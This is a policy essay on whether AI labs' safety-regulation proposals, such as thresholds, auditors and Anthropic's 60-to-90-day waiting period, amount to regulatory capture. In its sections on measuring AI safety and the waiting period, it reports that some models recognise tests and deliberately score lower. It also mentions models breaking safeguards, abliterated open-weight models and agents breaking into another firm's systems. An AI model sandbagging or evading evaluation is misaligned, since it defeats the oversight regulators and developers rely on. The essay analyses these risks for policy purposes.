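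A lab can keep a filter secret, but secrecy protects it less than a patent would, because a rival that designs its own filter doesn't violate a trade secret. Patents stopped Bosch from importing a saw it had designed itself. Filters also cost money every time somebody uses the model, like the safety device in the earlier two-firm example. As in that example, a lab that already runs good filters could gain from a rule requiring its rivals to run them too, even if it had no cost advantage.

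Security takes a lot of staff and engineering. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive work. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. The company has also found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. That count is a reason to doubt that Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals in security, though it may only mean that the company looked hard.

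Lasting exclusivity is therefore unlikely, but a temporary head start is quite possible. Amodei's fifth principle, which would hold back models above a capability threshold until their safety caught up, could create such a head start. A lab that met the requirement three months before its rivals would have the most capable models to itself during that time, even without a patent. That would be valuable because the leading American labs are so close in capability. Of the labs' proposals, this is probably the one under which a safety advantage would be most profitable.

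It isn't obvious which lab would benefit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all broken their developers' safeguards by September. A threshold based on such failures could stop the lab that asked for it.

### The race to the top

Amodei says Anthropic wants its rivals to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top", in which the company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and attracts employees through its reputation for responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice.

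This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then get a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

If Anthropic gives its methods away, it can't charge rivals for them, so publishing them is good evidence that it isn't seeking a captive market. But if it does safety work that its competitors skip, it could still have a financial reason to want them required to do the same work, like the firm in the two-firm example that had already fitted the device.

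As with SawStop's patent pledge, the timing of publication matters. If a lab released a method on the day regulators began to require the result it achieves, rivals could need months to catch up. The lab could show good faith by publishing well before then. Some secrecy would still be reasonable, since the details of a filter may help people get around it.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works better when Anthropic is the leading company, and that its lead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety practices. The strategy also means that Anthropic has to care about its market position, even if it cares mainly about safety.

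### Fixed costs and size thresholds

A fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of a bigger company's revenue. Suppose a frontier AI law costs each developer $20 million a year for evaluators, reports and extra staff. A lab with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion. Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of that on compliance.

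The real cost could be much higher. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that's right, the contract costs $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The same contract would cost the smaller lab 40 percent of its revenue, though it would presumably buy less evaluation.

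Size thresholds, such as the $500 million revenue cutoff in Anthropic's June framework, spare small developers this problem by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Bullock preferred to Anthropic's draft, has more than one tier. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that large developers would need yearly audits. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessment. For these developers, $20 million would be less than 0.4 percent of revenue.

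The cost falls hardest on a lab just above a revenue threshold. If its revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million, it would spend the whole increase on compliance. For a fast-growing company, the cost would soon be small relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue, for example, rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026. A lab that stayed mid-sized would face the same burden every year.

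Delays could hurt a lab more than the cost of compliance. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year and has to wait three months for an evaluator before it can release a model. It would spend $250 million in that time, more than twelve times the assumed compliance cost, and earn nothing from the new model. A richer competitor could cover its spending during the wait with income from existing products.

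Amuse on X fears a shortage of evaluators for this reason. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for evaluators every year. OpenAI's exception for missed federal deadlines would also help.

Thresholds protect open-weight developers much less, because some of them are large. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't filter their requests, watch for misuse or take the model back. OpenAI and Anthropic control access to their main models, so a rule requiring these safeguards would only cost them money, while an open-weight developer above the threshold couldn't comply.

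Open-weight models also pose a real safety problem. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse dangerous requests. Many are available online. A strict rule on open-weight models could therefore both protect the public and remove the labs' cheapest competition. A performance standard would at least let open-weight developers comply in another way, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, if they could show that it worked.

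### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks was suspicious of Anthropic's motives by May 2025. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him from a podcast that month. He accepted that job losses and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries, but said people were exaggerating them and that "there is an agenda here".

In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* reported.

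By August 2026 Sacks had left his White House job and was attacking a plan for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China pulled ahead, and said the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

Sacks concentrates on Anthropic, but his charge is more convincing against the leading labs as a group. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the FINRA-like body. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the idea. They are unlikely to have welcomed a plan to hand the market to Anthropic, but all of them might gain from rules that kept out newcomers and open-weight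 models, leaving buyers without a substitute.

Buyers currently have substitutes. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the quality-adjusted price of AI models has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

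Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks that the labs are commercially vulnerable and that governments shouldn't let them form a "safety cartel". His criticism could hold even if the labs are honest, since they may believe in the danger, know more about it than legislators do, and still recommend rules that suit companies like themselves.

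Supporters of open-weight models have accused the big labs of regulatory capture since at least 2023. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, lists accusations that seem to serve the accusers' own interests, including statements by Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But a company that a rule might exclude also has good reason to read the rule closely.

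Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious because the labs called for a slowdown just as cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. But the timing also fits a concern about safety. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay on slowing down. In 2023, Amodei had already asked the Senate for a system of testing and audits.

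### Exemptions, delays and liability

In August 2026, Amodei responded to Sacks and others by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support his claim about small developers. They don't resolve von Thun's objection, because some competitors are large enough for the law to cover. Amodei also said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but no one can judge whether they do until he spells them out.

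Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even though chains probably find compliance easier. The example shows that safety rules don't have to destroy competition. But opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model, and when a market has only a handful of leading firms, losing one reduces competition more.

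Anthropic's defenders can also point to its delays. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that outsiders can't verify the company's later six-week training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. The post does accept that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic's stock-market filing reported a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

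According to the same post, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the six-week delay made headlines. The rise is only weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Anthropic could still gain from a mandate even if its delays were very expensive, because a company that slows down alone has more reason to want a law that slows everyone. The delays are better evidence against the claim that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to burden others, since a company doing that would have less reason to burden itself.

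Anthropic's opposition to immunity from lawsuits also counts in its favour, because a firm that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably ask for immunity in return. Liability tends to grow with the harm a company does, so, unlike a fixed cost, it doesn't fall most heavily on small labs, though one large judgment could bankrupt a small lab.

The evidence on state laws is mixed. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major lab to back California's SB 53. But the company's October draft would have overridden some of the state powers that Amodei defended in November 2026.

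### Would a lab accept rules stricter than its own practice?

A lab's support for a rule is weak evidence about its motives if the lab already complies, as Anthropic largely did with SB 53. Support for a stricter rule is stronger evidence, because the lab would have to pay for something new. But it doesn't prove good intentions, since a company may accept higher costs if its rivals' costs would rise even more.

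Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is stricter than the 14 days that Anthropic is trying. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a model of how AI research might speed up. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were modest because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. By this estimate, a mandatory 60-day wait would delay superintelligence about 89 days longer than Anthropic's own policy.

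A waiting period is also a poor way to raise rivals' costs. Every covered lab would wait equally long, however good it was at safety, unless the regulator extended the wait for some of them. The lab with the best new model would lose the most by not using it. Foreign developers might not have to wait, and 126 days is about as long as Mozilla's estimate of the lead over open-weight models. (Those developers might slow down too, if they depend on copying the leaders.) Amodei therefore has a commercial as well as a strategic reason to ask for export controls alongside the wait.

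An essay commits a company to little when the law it describes is unlikely to pass. Punto Informatico notes that President Trump could veto an AI law even though Democrats had won control of the new Congress. A company's lobbying on an actual bill is better evidence than an essay. Bullock complains that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, its own October draft, which did not attempt what Amodei's essay describes.

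As a test, Bullock suggests in the Common Dreams article that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws but says he would love to be wrong.

The October draft is also some evidence against Sacks's view. Models would not have had to wait for approval, because the government would have had to go to court to block one. Labs would have had to pay for periodic evaluations, a fixed cost, but a company that wanted to use regulation to hurt its competitors would probably have asked for much more. The draft looks more like the work of a company that wants predictable rules and limits on the government's power over its products.

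### Capture through weak rules

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict ones that protect established companies. The researchers count a weak rule as regulatory capture if it results from industry influence and harms the public interest.

The lead author held 17 anonymous interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. In 15 of the interviews, experts said the industry influences policy by shaping which issues get onto the agenda, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. These counts partly reflect the method, because the interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence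 before asking which mattered.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that such accusations can be premature while the debate continues. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before SB 53 and all the labs' 2026 proposals. Still, the result shows that people who study capture in AI don't necessarily use the term as Sacks does.

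In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 ways in which companies influence regulation and found 249 instances. One of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for fewer rules. The study counts what journalists reported, and the researchers say it doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

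A weak mandate can also be valuable to a lab in itself. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that under Amodei's proposal companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They doubt that anyone knows how to predict reliably whether a model will become dangerous. If they're right, a lab could pass every required test and reassure its customers without being much safer.

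### Rules that bind a lab's customers

A lab could also gain from a rule that binds companies building products on its models. One expert told Wei and colleagues that capture might involve shifting requirements from model developers to the firms that deploy the models.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule could make AI less safe. In the paper's model, a lab builds a general-purpose AI system with some level of safety. A specialist firm adapts it for a particular use and can add more safety. The two companies share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

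In a simple case of their equations, revenue is twice the final level of safety, and the two firms split it equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table gives the results under different rules.

| Rule | Safety the lab adds | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
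| Lab must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Lab must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If the rule binds only the specialist, the lab stops spending on safety because it knows its customer will have to reach 0.9 anyway. The final product is less safe than it would be without the rule, and the lab earns more. If the rules bind both firms, safety improves and both earn more than they would without a rule. Each firm's safety work benefits the other, so both do too little of it when they act alone. A lab could therefore have a good commercial reason to want a mandate that binds itself as well as its customers.

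In this example, the lab profits most from a weak rule on its customers and loses slightly if the rule applies only to the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly proposed rules for developers like themselves, which isn't the most profitable arrangement in the model.

The perverse result in Laufer and colleagues' model depends on its assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one lab that sells to several competing firms and found that minimum safety levels increased spending on safety, whether they applied to the lab or to its customers. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

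The lab in Tsoy's model may still spend too little on safety, because its customers keep part of the benefit. A strict rule lowers the lab's profits and may drive it out of the market. Tsoy studied ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and left out catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the frontier labs' proposals. The main analysis in both papers also includes only one lab, so neither tests Sacks's claim that a lab could use a mandate against its rivals.

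## When does a rule deserve support although its sponsor profits?

A safety mandate can both enrich its sponsor and make the public safer. In the model of an AI lab and its specialist customer, for example, rules that applied to both firms improved the product and raised both firms' profits. A legislator therefore can't decide how to vote just from knowing that the sponsor will profit, and scholars disagree about how much that should count.

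### Suspicion, harnessing and indifference

Public choice economists, who study politicians and officials as people with their own interests, treat a sponsor's gain as a warning. They call the pursuit of profit through government favours rent seeking. The Cato Institute (1996), a free-market think tank, explains that a few firms receive the benefits while everybody shares the costs. Its example is American sugar subsidies, which cost consumers an estimated $1.4 billion a year in higher prices. Another Cato Institute article disputes the idea that environmental regulation is an exception, where self-interest "is what is being controlled, not what is doing the controlling".

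Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this reasoning to AI. He expects the big technology companies to shape any law written specifically for them, and he doubts that legislators can know enough about a fast-changing technology to write a good one. He would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contracts and injury, which long predates the AI industry. That is sensible for defamation by a chatbot but less reassuring for a biological attack, because a court can only award damages afterwards and the company may not be able to pay them.

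Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell think governments can use private gain. In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994), they conclude from a set of environmental cases that regulations work best when they benefit the firms they regulate. In what they call a "Stiglerian" situation, the regulated firms gain and the costs are spread widely, so the firms lobby for the rule and keep defending it. In an "Olsonian" situation, named after the economist Mancur Olson, the benefits are spread widely and a few firms bear the costs. The rule is unstable because those firms fight harder than the many people who each gain a little. Oye and Maxwell suggest compensating the losers so that they behave more like winners.

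Oye and Maxwell (1993), in *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, describe the same Stiglerian situation that the Cato Institute complains about, in which regulation has concentrated benefits and dispersed costs. Oye and Maxwell acknowledge that capture may help to protect shared resources at the expense of consumers and of firms that want to enter the market, and they call this observation "perverse". But it answers a different complaint. The Federalist Society's *Domestic Regulation and International Trade* objects that people who believe in public-spirited regulation never explain what would produce it. Oye and Maxwell's answer is that self-interest sometimes produces such regulation.

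On the third view, only effects and procedure matter, not motive. American antitrust law treats lobbying roughly this way, since it protected the railroads' campaign against truckers despite the campaign's anticompetitive purpose. Cost-benefit analysis also ignores motive. The CPSC left SawStop's royalties out of its calculation, and would have done so whether or not SawStop sought a profit.

California's furniture flammability rule (TB 117) and the CFC treaty show how these views differ. Both had industry supporters who expected to profit. Suspicion of those supporters would have served the public well on the furniture rule but badly on the treaty. The stability Oye and Maxwell describe was a virtue in the treaty, but the furniture rule was also stable, lasting 38 years. Judging only by effects would have distinguished the good rule from the bad one if someone had measured the effects properly.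 But for years, much of the evidence lawmakers heard about treated foam came from companies that sold the chemicals.

A sponsor's motive matters most when the sponsor also supplies the evidence. Legislators have good reason to discount the figures of a sponsor that stands to profit, unless independent researchers can check the benefits and costs, in which case knowing about the profit adds little.

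### Does a visible beneficiary cost a rule public trust?

The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a British free-market think tank, advises reformers to show who gains from a government programme because this can reduce the programme's "perceived legitimacy". This is advice on how to win an argument, and the institute gives no evidence that it works. If it does, it would work against good rules as well as bad ones.

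The table-saw rule is the best example of a sponsor's profit reducing support for a rule. SawStop's patent lost the rule at least one potential supporter, Representative Duncan, who admired the technology. But governments signed the CFC treaty even though European producers openly distrusted DuPont's motives.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think widespread belief in capture weakens trust in government. They cite polling that put Americans' trust in the federal government below 20 percent. But they also cite a Harris poll from about the same time in which 73 percent wanted stricter regulation of food safety and 67 percent wanted it for consumer products. Evidently, people can distrust the government and still want it to make products safer. Neither poll covered a rule with a known commercial sponsor, so the harm to public trust is plausible but unproven.

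Whether such a rule deserves support probably depends on whether the sponsor's gain looks avoidable. SawStop's critics could point to its refusal to promise licenses, which was harder to defend than the extra saws it would sell.

### The Carpenter-Moss standard

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both at Harvard, complain that people diagnose capture far too easily. Every regulation moves money around, so anybody who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Somebody who alleges it should do three things:

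1. Give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive alone does not prove that an industry captured its regulator. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police would want to question the son, but the argument would not be enough to convict him. An industry might also benefit from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because the rule serves both the public and the industry.

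One of Carpenter and Moss's examples concerns American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that these firms liked the barrier the limits posed to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support, or the difficulty of changing American law would produce the same behavior.

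The standard can also clear a regulator accused of favoring existing firms. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report research that found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

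A captured rule may still be worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if the rule remains better than no rule, and "strong" if the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. In a footnote, they express this in terms of a rule's benefits (B), its costs (K), and the loss due to capture (C). If zero is the smallest acceptable net benefit, capture is strong only when C is greater than B − K. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

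Some scholars also count "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken or remove rules that would have served the public. They think it is now more common than the kind Stigler described.

The standard has two difficulties. Companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, so requiring proof of intent will let some guilty ones go. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are the bigger problem at present. People also disagree about what the public interest is. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have failed to find an objective test of capture because the definition contains a value judgement. An article in ProMarket adds that few people are qualified to apply such a test without bias. Requiring a defeasible account doesn't remove the disagreement, but it makes critics say what they think the rule should have achieved.

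### Performance standards and the trouble with measuring AI safety

A performance standard prevents a sponsor from writing its own product into the law. The CFC treaty is good evidence that leaving the method open can work, since most users replaced CFCs with something the chemical companies didn't sell. The protection fails if one company's patents cover every practical method, as Bosch discovered. It also fails if the test measures the wrong thing, as California's did when it applied a small flame to bare foam. Before adopting a standard, a regulator could require proof that at least two unrelated companies can meet it without a license from the sponsor.

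Measuring a saw's safety is fairly simple because a saw behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a workshop, but an AI model may behave differently when tested. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that it is becoming harder to find out everything a frontier model can do. There is evidence that some models recognise when people are testing them, and that some deliberately do worse on the tests. A law that banned any model scoring above a certain level on a test of weapons knowledge could therefore let through a model that had the knowledge but deliberately scored below the limit.

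Mehta proposes several measures of risk, modelled on the rules that make banks hold capital against losses. One of them, the Alignment Robustness Score, would measure from 0 to 1 how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to provoke it. But a model that detects the test could behave safely during it and differently in use.

Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave:

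weighted hours = hours × independence × access

The total is calculated by multiplying each team's hours by its scores for independence and access, then adding the results. Independence is scored up to 1. Access is 1.0 for a team that can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for one that can only send it ordinary requests. A fully independent team that spends 1,000 hours sending ordinary requests would therefore contribute 200 weighted hours. If the lab's own staff scored 0.2 for independence, 1,000 hours of their work with full access would also contribute 200. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and points out that a heavily tested model isn't necessarily safer. A rule based on this total would require a certain amount of testing rather than a safety result, and whoever chose the weights would decide how much each team's work counted.

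Some parts of AI safety are easier to measure than others. Evaluators can send a filter thousands of dangerous requests and count how many get through, or hire people to try to steal a model. Loss of control is the hardest to measure, because what matters is how a model behaves when its inputs suggest nobody is checking, or in a situation nobody thought to test. A performance standard for that would currently be mostly guesswork. This gives the labs a respectable reason to ask for rules that require procedures, such as outside evaluations and waiting periods, instead of results.

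### Licenses and disclosure

A binding license, agreed before the regulator adopts a rule, stops a patent owner from charging whatever it likes once everybody has to comply. The license should cover every patent a competitor needs, state the royalty, and allow prototypes as well as sales. SawStop's pledge fell short because it covered only one patent and began on the day the rule took effect, so it didn't license competitors to build prototypes before then.

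The suspicious view and Oye and Maxwell's differ on whether the license should be free. In the earlier two-firm example, the mandate with a royalty of 15 was worth having only if it prevented harm of at least 482. A free license would lower that figure to 344, which is better for society, but it would leave the sponsor with no commercial reason to propose a mandate. Allowing the royalty costs society 138, which is worth accepting if the mandate prevents harm greater than 482 and nobody else would get the rule passed.

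AI labs rely more on secrecy than on patents, so their nearest equivalent is publishing a safety method well before the law requires its results.

Disclosure of patents and funding would have warned California about Unocal and lawmakers about Citizens for Fire Safety, but it only works if somebody uses the information. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of three cases in which poorly organised groups beat well-organised ones in Congress, each after alarming stories in the press. One case produced the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic waste, which followed the scandal at Love Canal. Three successes don't show how often publicity fails. But in another study, covering the early twentieth century, lawmakers were more likely to depart from their usual voting patterns after investigative journalism on an issue.

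A company can also refuse to disclose its patents, as SawStop did when UL asked which ones a standard would require. A stronger rule would forbid a company that failed to disclose a patent from enforcing it against firms that were only complying with the law.

### Who supplies the evidence

Independent estimates of costs and benefits protect a regulator from a sponsor's optimism and its opponents' pessimism. In the United States, an office within OMB reviews major regulations. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, whose argument Moss and Carpenter summarise, think this office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry rather than one. They also want it to review decisions not to regulate, which would help against corrosive capture. But the office answers to the president, so it may follow his politics, and it can't do much with bad data. Airbag costs were easy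 to check because engineers could take the airbags apart, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how many a law would prevent.

A regulator with its own technical staff depends less on what companies tell it. Moss and Carpenter cite Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison of federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration built up scientific expertise and gained some independence from the industries it regulates, while the agency that oversees gun dealers had much less. The comparison covers only a handful of agencies, and political support may explain part of the difference. Experts can also absorb an industry's assumptions without being bribed, especially if they used to work in that industry or hope to.

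*Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a model in which an industry that can influence its regulator has more reason to produce useful information, so shutting companies out completely is not generally the best arrangement. A regulator's staff are probably most useful for checking what companies submit.

Public comments on AI policy give some idea of what companies submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. These findings contrast with other researchers' warnings that companies could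 overwhelm regulators with technical information.

About half of businesses' comments cited their own research, and the difference from other groups wasn't statistically reliable. Just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55 percent of all self-citations. Preprints (papers released before peer review) made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38 percent of universities', though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

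Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how industry captures AI regulators. This is reasonable, but a citation count misses cases where a lab describes its own unpublished data without citing anything or meets officials in private. The study also didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, since the companies cite so little evidence themselves, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard this infers a motive from a correlation.

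Regulators can get published research from universities and civil society groups, but they may have to order companies to hand over facts that only the companies know.

### Auditors, thresholds and review

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pooled fund, both of which Anthropic suggested in June 2026, would remove most of their incentive to please the companies they audit. Neither would give auditors access to the model or keep them from favoring a lab where they want to work.

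Using several auditors might help prevent collusion. Moss and Carpenter cite a theoretical argument that dividing oversight among regulators makes collusion harder, because a company would have to win over all of them. They also cite the objection that in a complicated industry this may leave each regulator with too little expertise. With AI models, it would be better to give two evaluators full access than to split the information between them.

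A size threshold exempts small firms from a rule's fixed costs, which protects them whether or not anyone meant the rule to harm them. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms, and called this predation. Carpenter and Moss object to the accusation, but if the burden was real, an exemption would have relieved it. However, a small developer can still build something dangerous, and a growing one faces a sudden cost when it crosses the threshold. Mehta would instead raise requirements gradually as a model's risk increases, and put the heaviest burden on labs whose failure would affect everybody else.

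Scheduled review is meant to catch rules that are obsolete or never worked. Agencies often avoid updating rules because the procedure has become slow and legally risky, a problem Dickinson calls ossification. Mehta recommends reviewing AI labs' reporting requirements at least yearly, with a faster route for emergencies. Livermore and Revesz add that repeated reviews make capture harder, because a company has to win every time.

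But the same is true of a good rule's supporters. Mehta notes that American regulators tightened their system for designating risky financial firms in 2023, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change. A rule that stays in force until the regulator replaces it is safer from such reversals than one that expires unless renewed.

### The table-saw rule

The CPSC argued that the mandate would serve the public by preventing injuries that cost more than the technology. That argument would fail if the new blade guards already prevented most of those injuries. With the error in its calculation corrected, the agency's figures imply a net benefit of about $1.1 to $2.1 billion a year.

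Whether the proposal shifted policy away from the public interest depends on what it is compared with. On the CPSC's figures, the public would have been better off with the rule than without it. But it would have been better off still if the agency had first secured licenses for SawStop's competitors. That shortfall would be weak capture if SawStop had caused it.

SawStop wanted the rule and worked for it, but the CPSC took its limit on cut depth from injury research and did not require a particular method. The agency went ahead even though SawStop refused to promise licenses. That looks more like a regulator's misjudgement than control by one company, so the third part of the standard is missing.

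The toolmakers that lobbied against the rule deserve the same scrutiny. If the CPSC's estimates were right, dropping the rule in 2025 moved policy away from the public interest and toward theirs, which would be corrosive capture. But the change of commissioners explains the decision better than the lobbying does, so this accusation also fails on causation.

The rule would have deserved support if competitors had been able to license all the necessary patents from the day the CPSC adopted it. Even if we treat SawStop's expected royalties of $30 to $35 million a year as a pure loss, they come to about 3 percent of the lower estimate of the net benefit. The danger was that competitors wouldn't get a license at any reasonable price.

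Oye and Maxwell's idea of compensation suggests that the government could instead buy the patents. Ten years of royalties would cost at most $350 million, about a third of one year's net benefit on the lower estimate. SawStop might have asked for more, since it also expected to sell more saws. But the bill in Congress would have delayed the rule for at least five years, losing $5.5 billion or more in net benefits on the same estimate. If the toolmakers were right about the guards, neither the rule nor the purchase would have been worthwhile, so the CPSC should also have planned to compare injuries on saws with brakes and saws with guards a few years later.

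### The waiting period for new AI models

Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one is harder to judge, because there are no injury statistics. The wait is supposed to serve the public by giving evaluators time to find dangerous faults before they affect the model's successor. To make this justification testable, Amodei would have to say what evidence would count against it. For example, 60 days would be too long if evaluators found nearly every serious fault in the first two weeks, and too short if they were still finding new ones on day 60. Anthropic could supply some of this evidence by publishing the faults it finds during its own 14-day waits and the day it finds each one.

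No law has passed, so there is no policy change to measure, but we can still check whether the proposed terms favour the sponsor. The main term is neutral, since every covered lab would face the same wait. The exemption for safety work is more worrying. Research on making a model reliable often makes it more useful too, so a lab with a large safety programme could keep learning from its new model during the wait. Anthropic would probably benefit. A regulator, not the lab, should decide which work qualifies.

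Amodei argued publicly for the waiting period, but Anthropic's draft bill from the month before didn't include it. Nobody can show from this evidence that Anthropic is using the waiting period to capture a regulator. If labs later lobbied Congress to shorten the wait, or to let each lab decide which models were "much more capable", that could be corrosive capture, and it would be at least as damaging as capture through the waiting period.

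A performance standard would let a lab's staff start using a model as soon as it passed a safety test. This would reward the lab that knew the test best, although it sounds fairer than a fixed wait. A model might also pass by recognising the test. A fixed wait is crude but depends much less on measurements that nobody trusts yet. An evaluator with access to a lab's internal records could check whether staff had used the model too early.

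The wait therefore gives Anthropic little that its rivals wouldn't also get, so the sponsor's profit is a weak reason to oppose it. A better objection is that nobody has shown 60 days to be enough. Regulators would need to revisit that number often, because with up to six generations of models a year, even Mehta's yearly review might come too late. Congress could instead require a review after every second generation.
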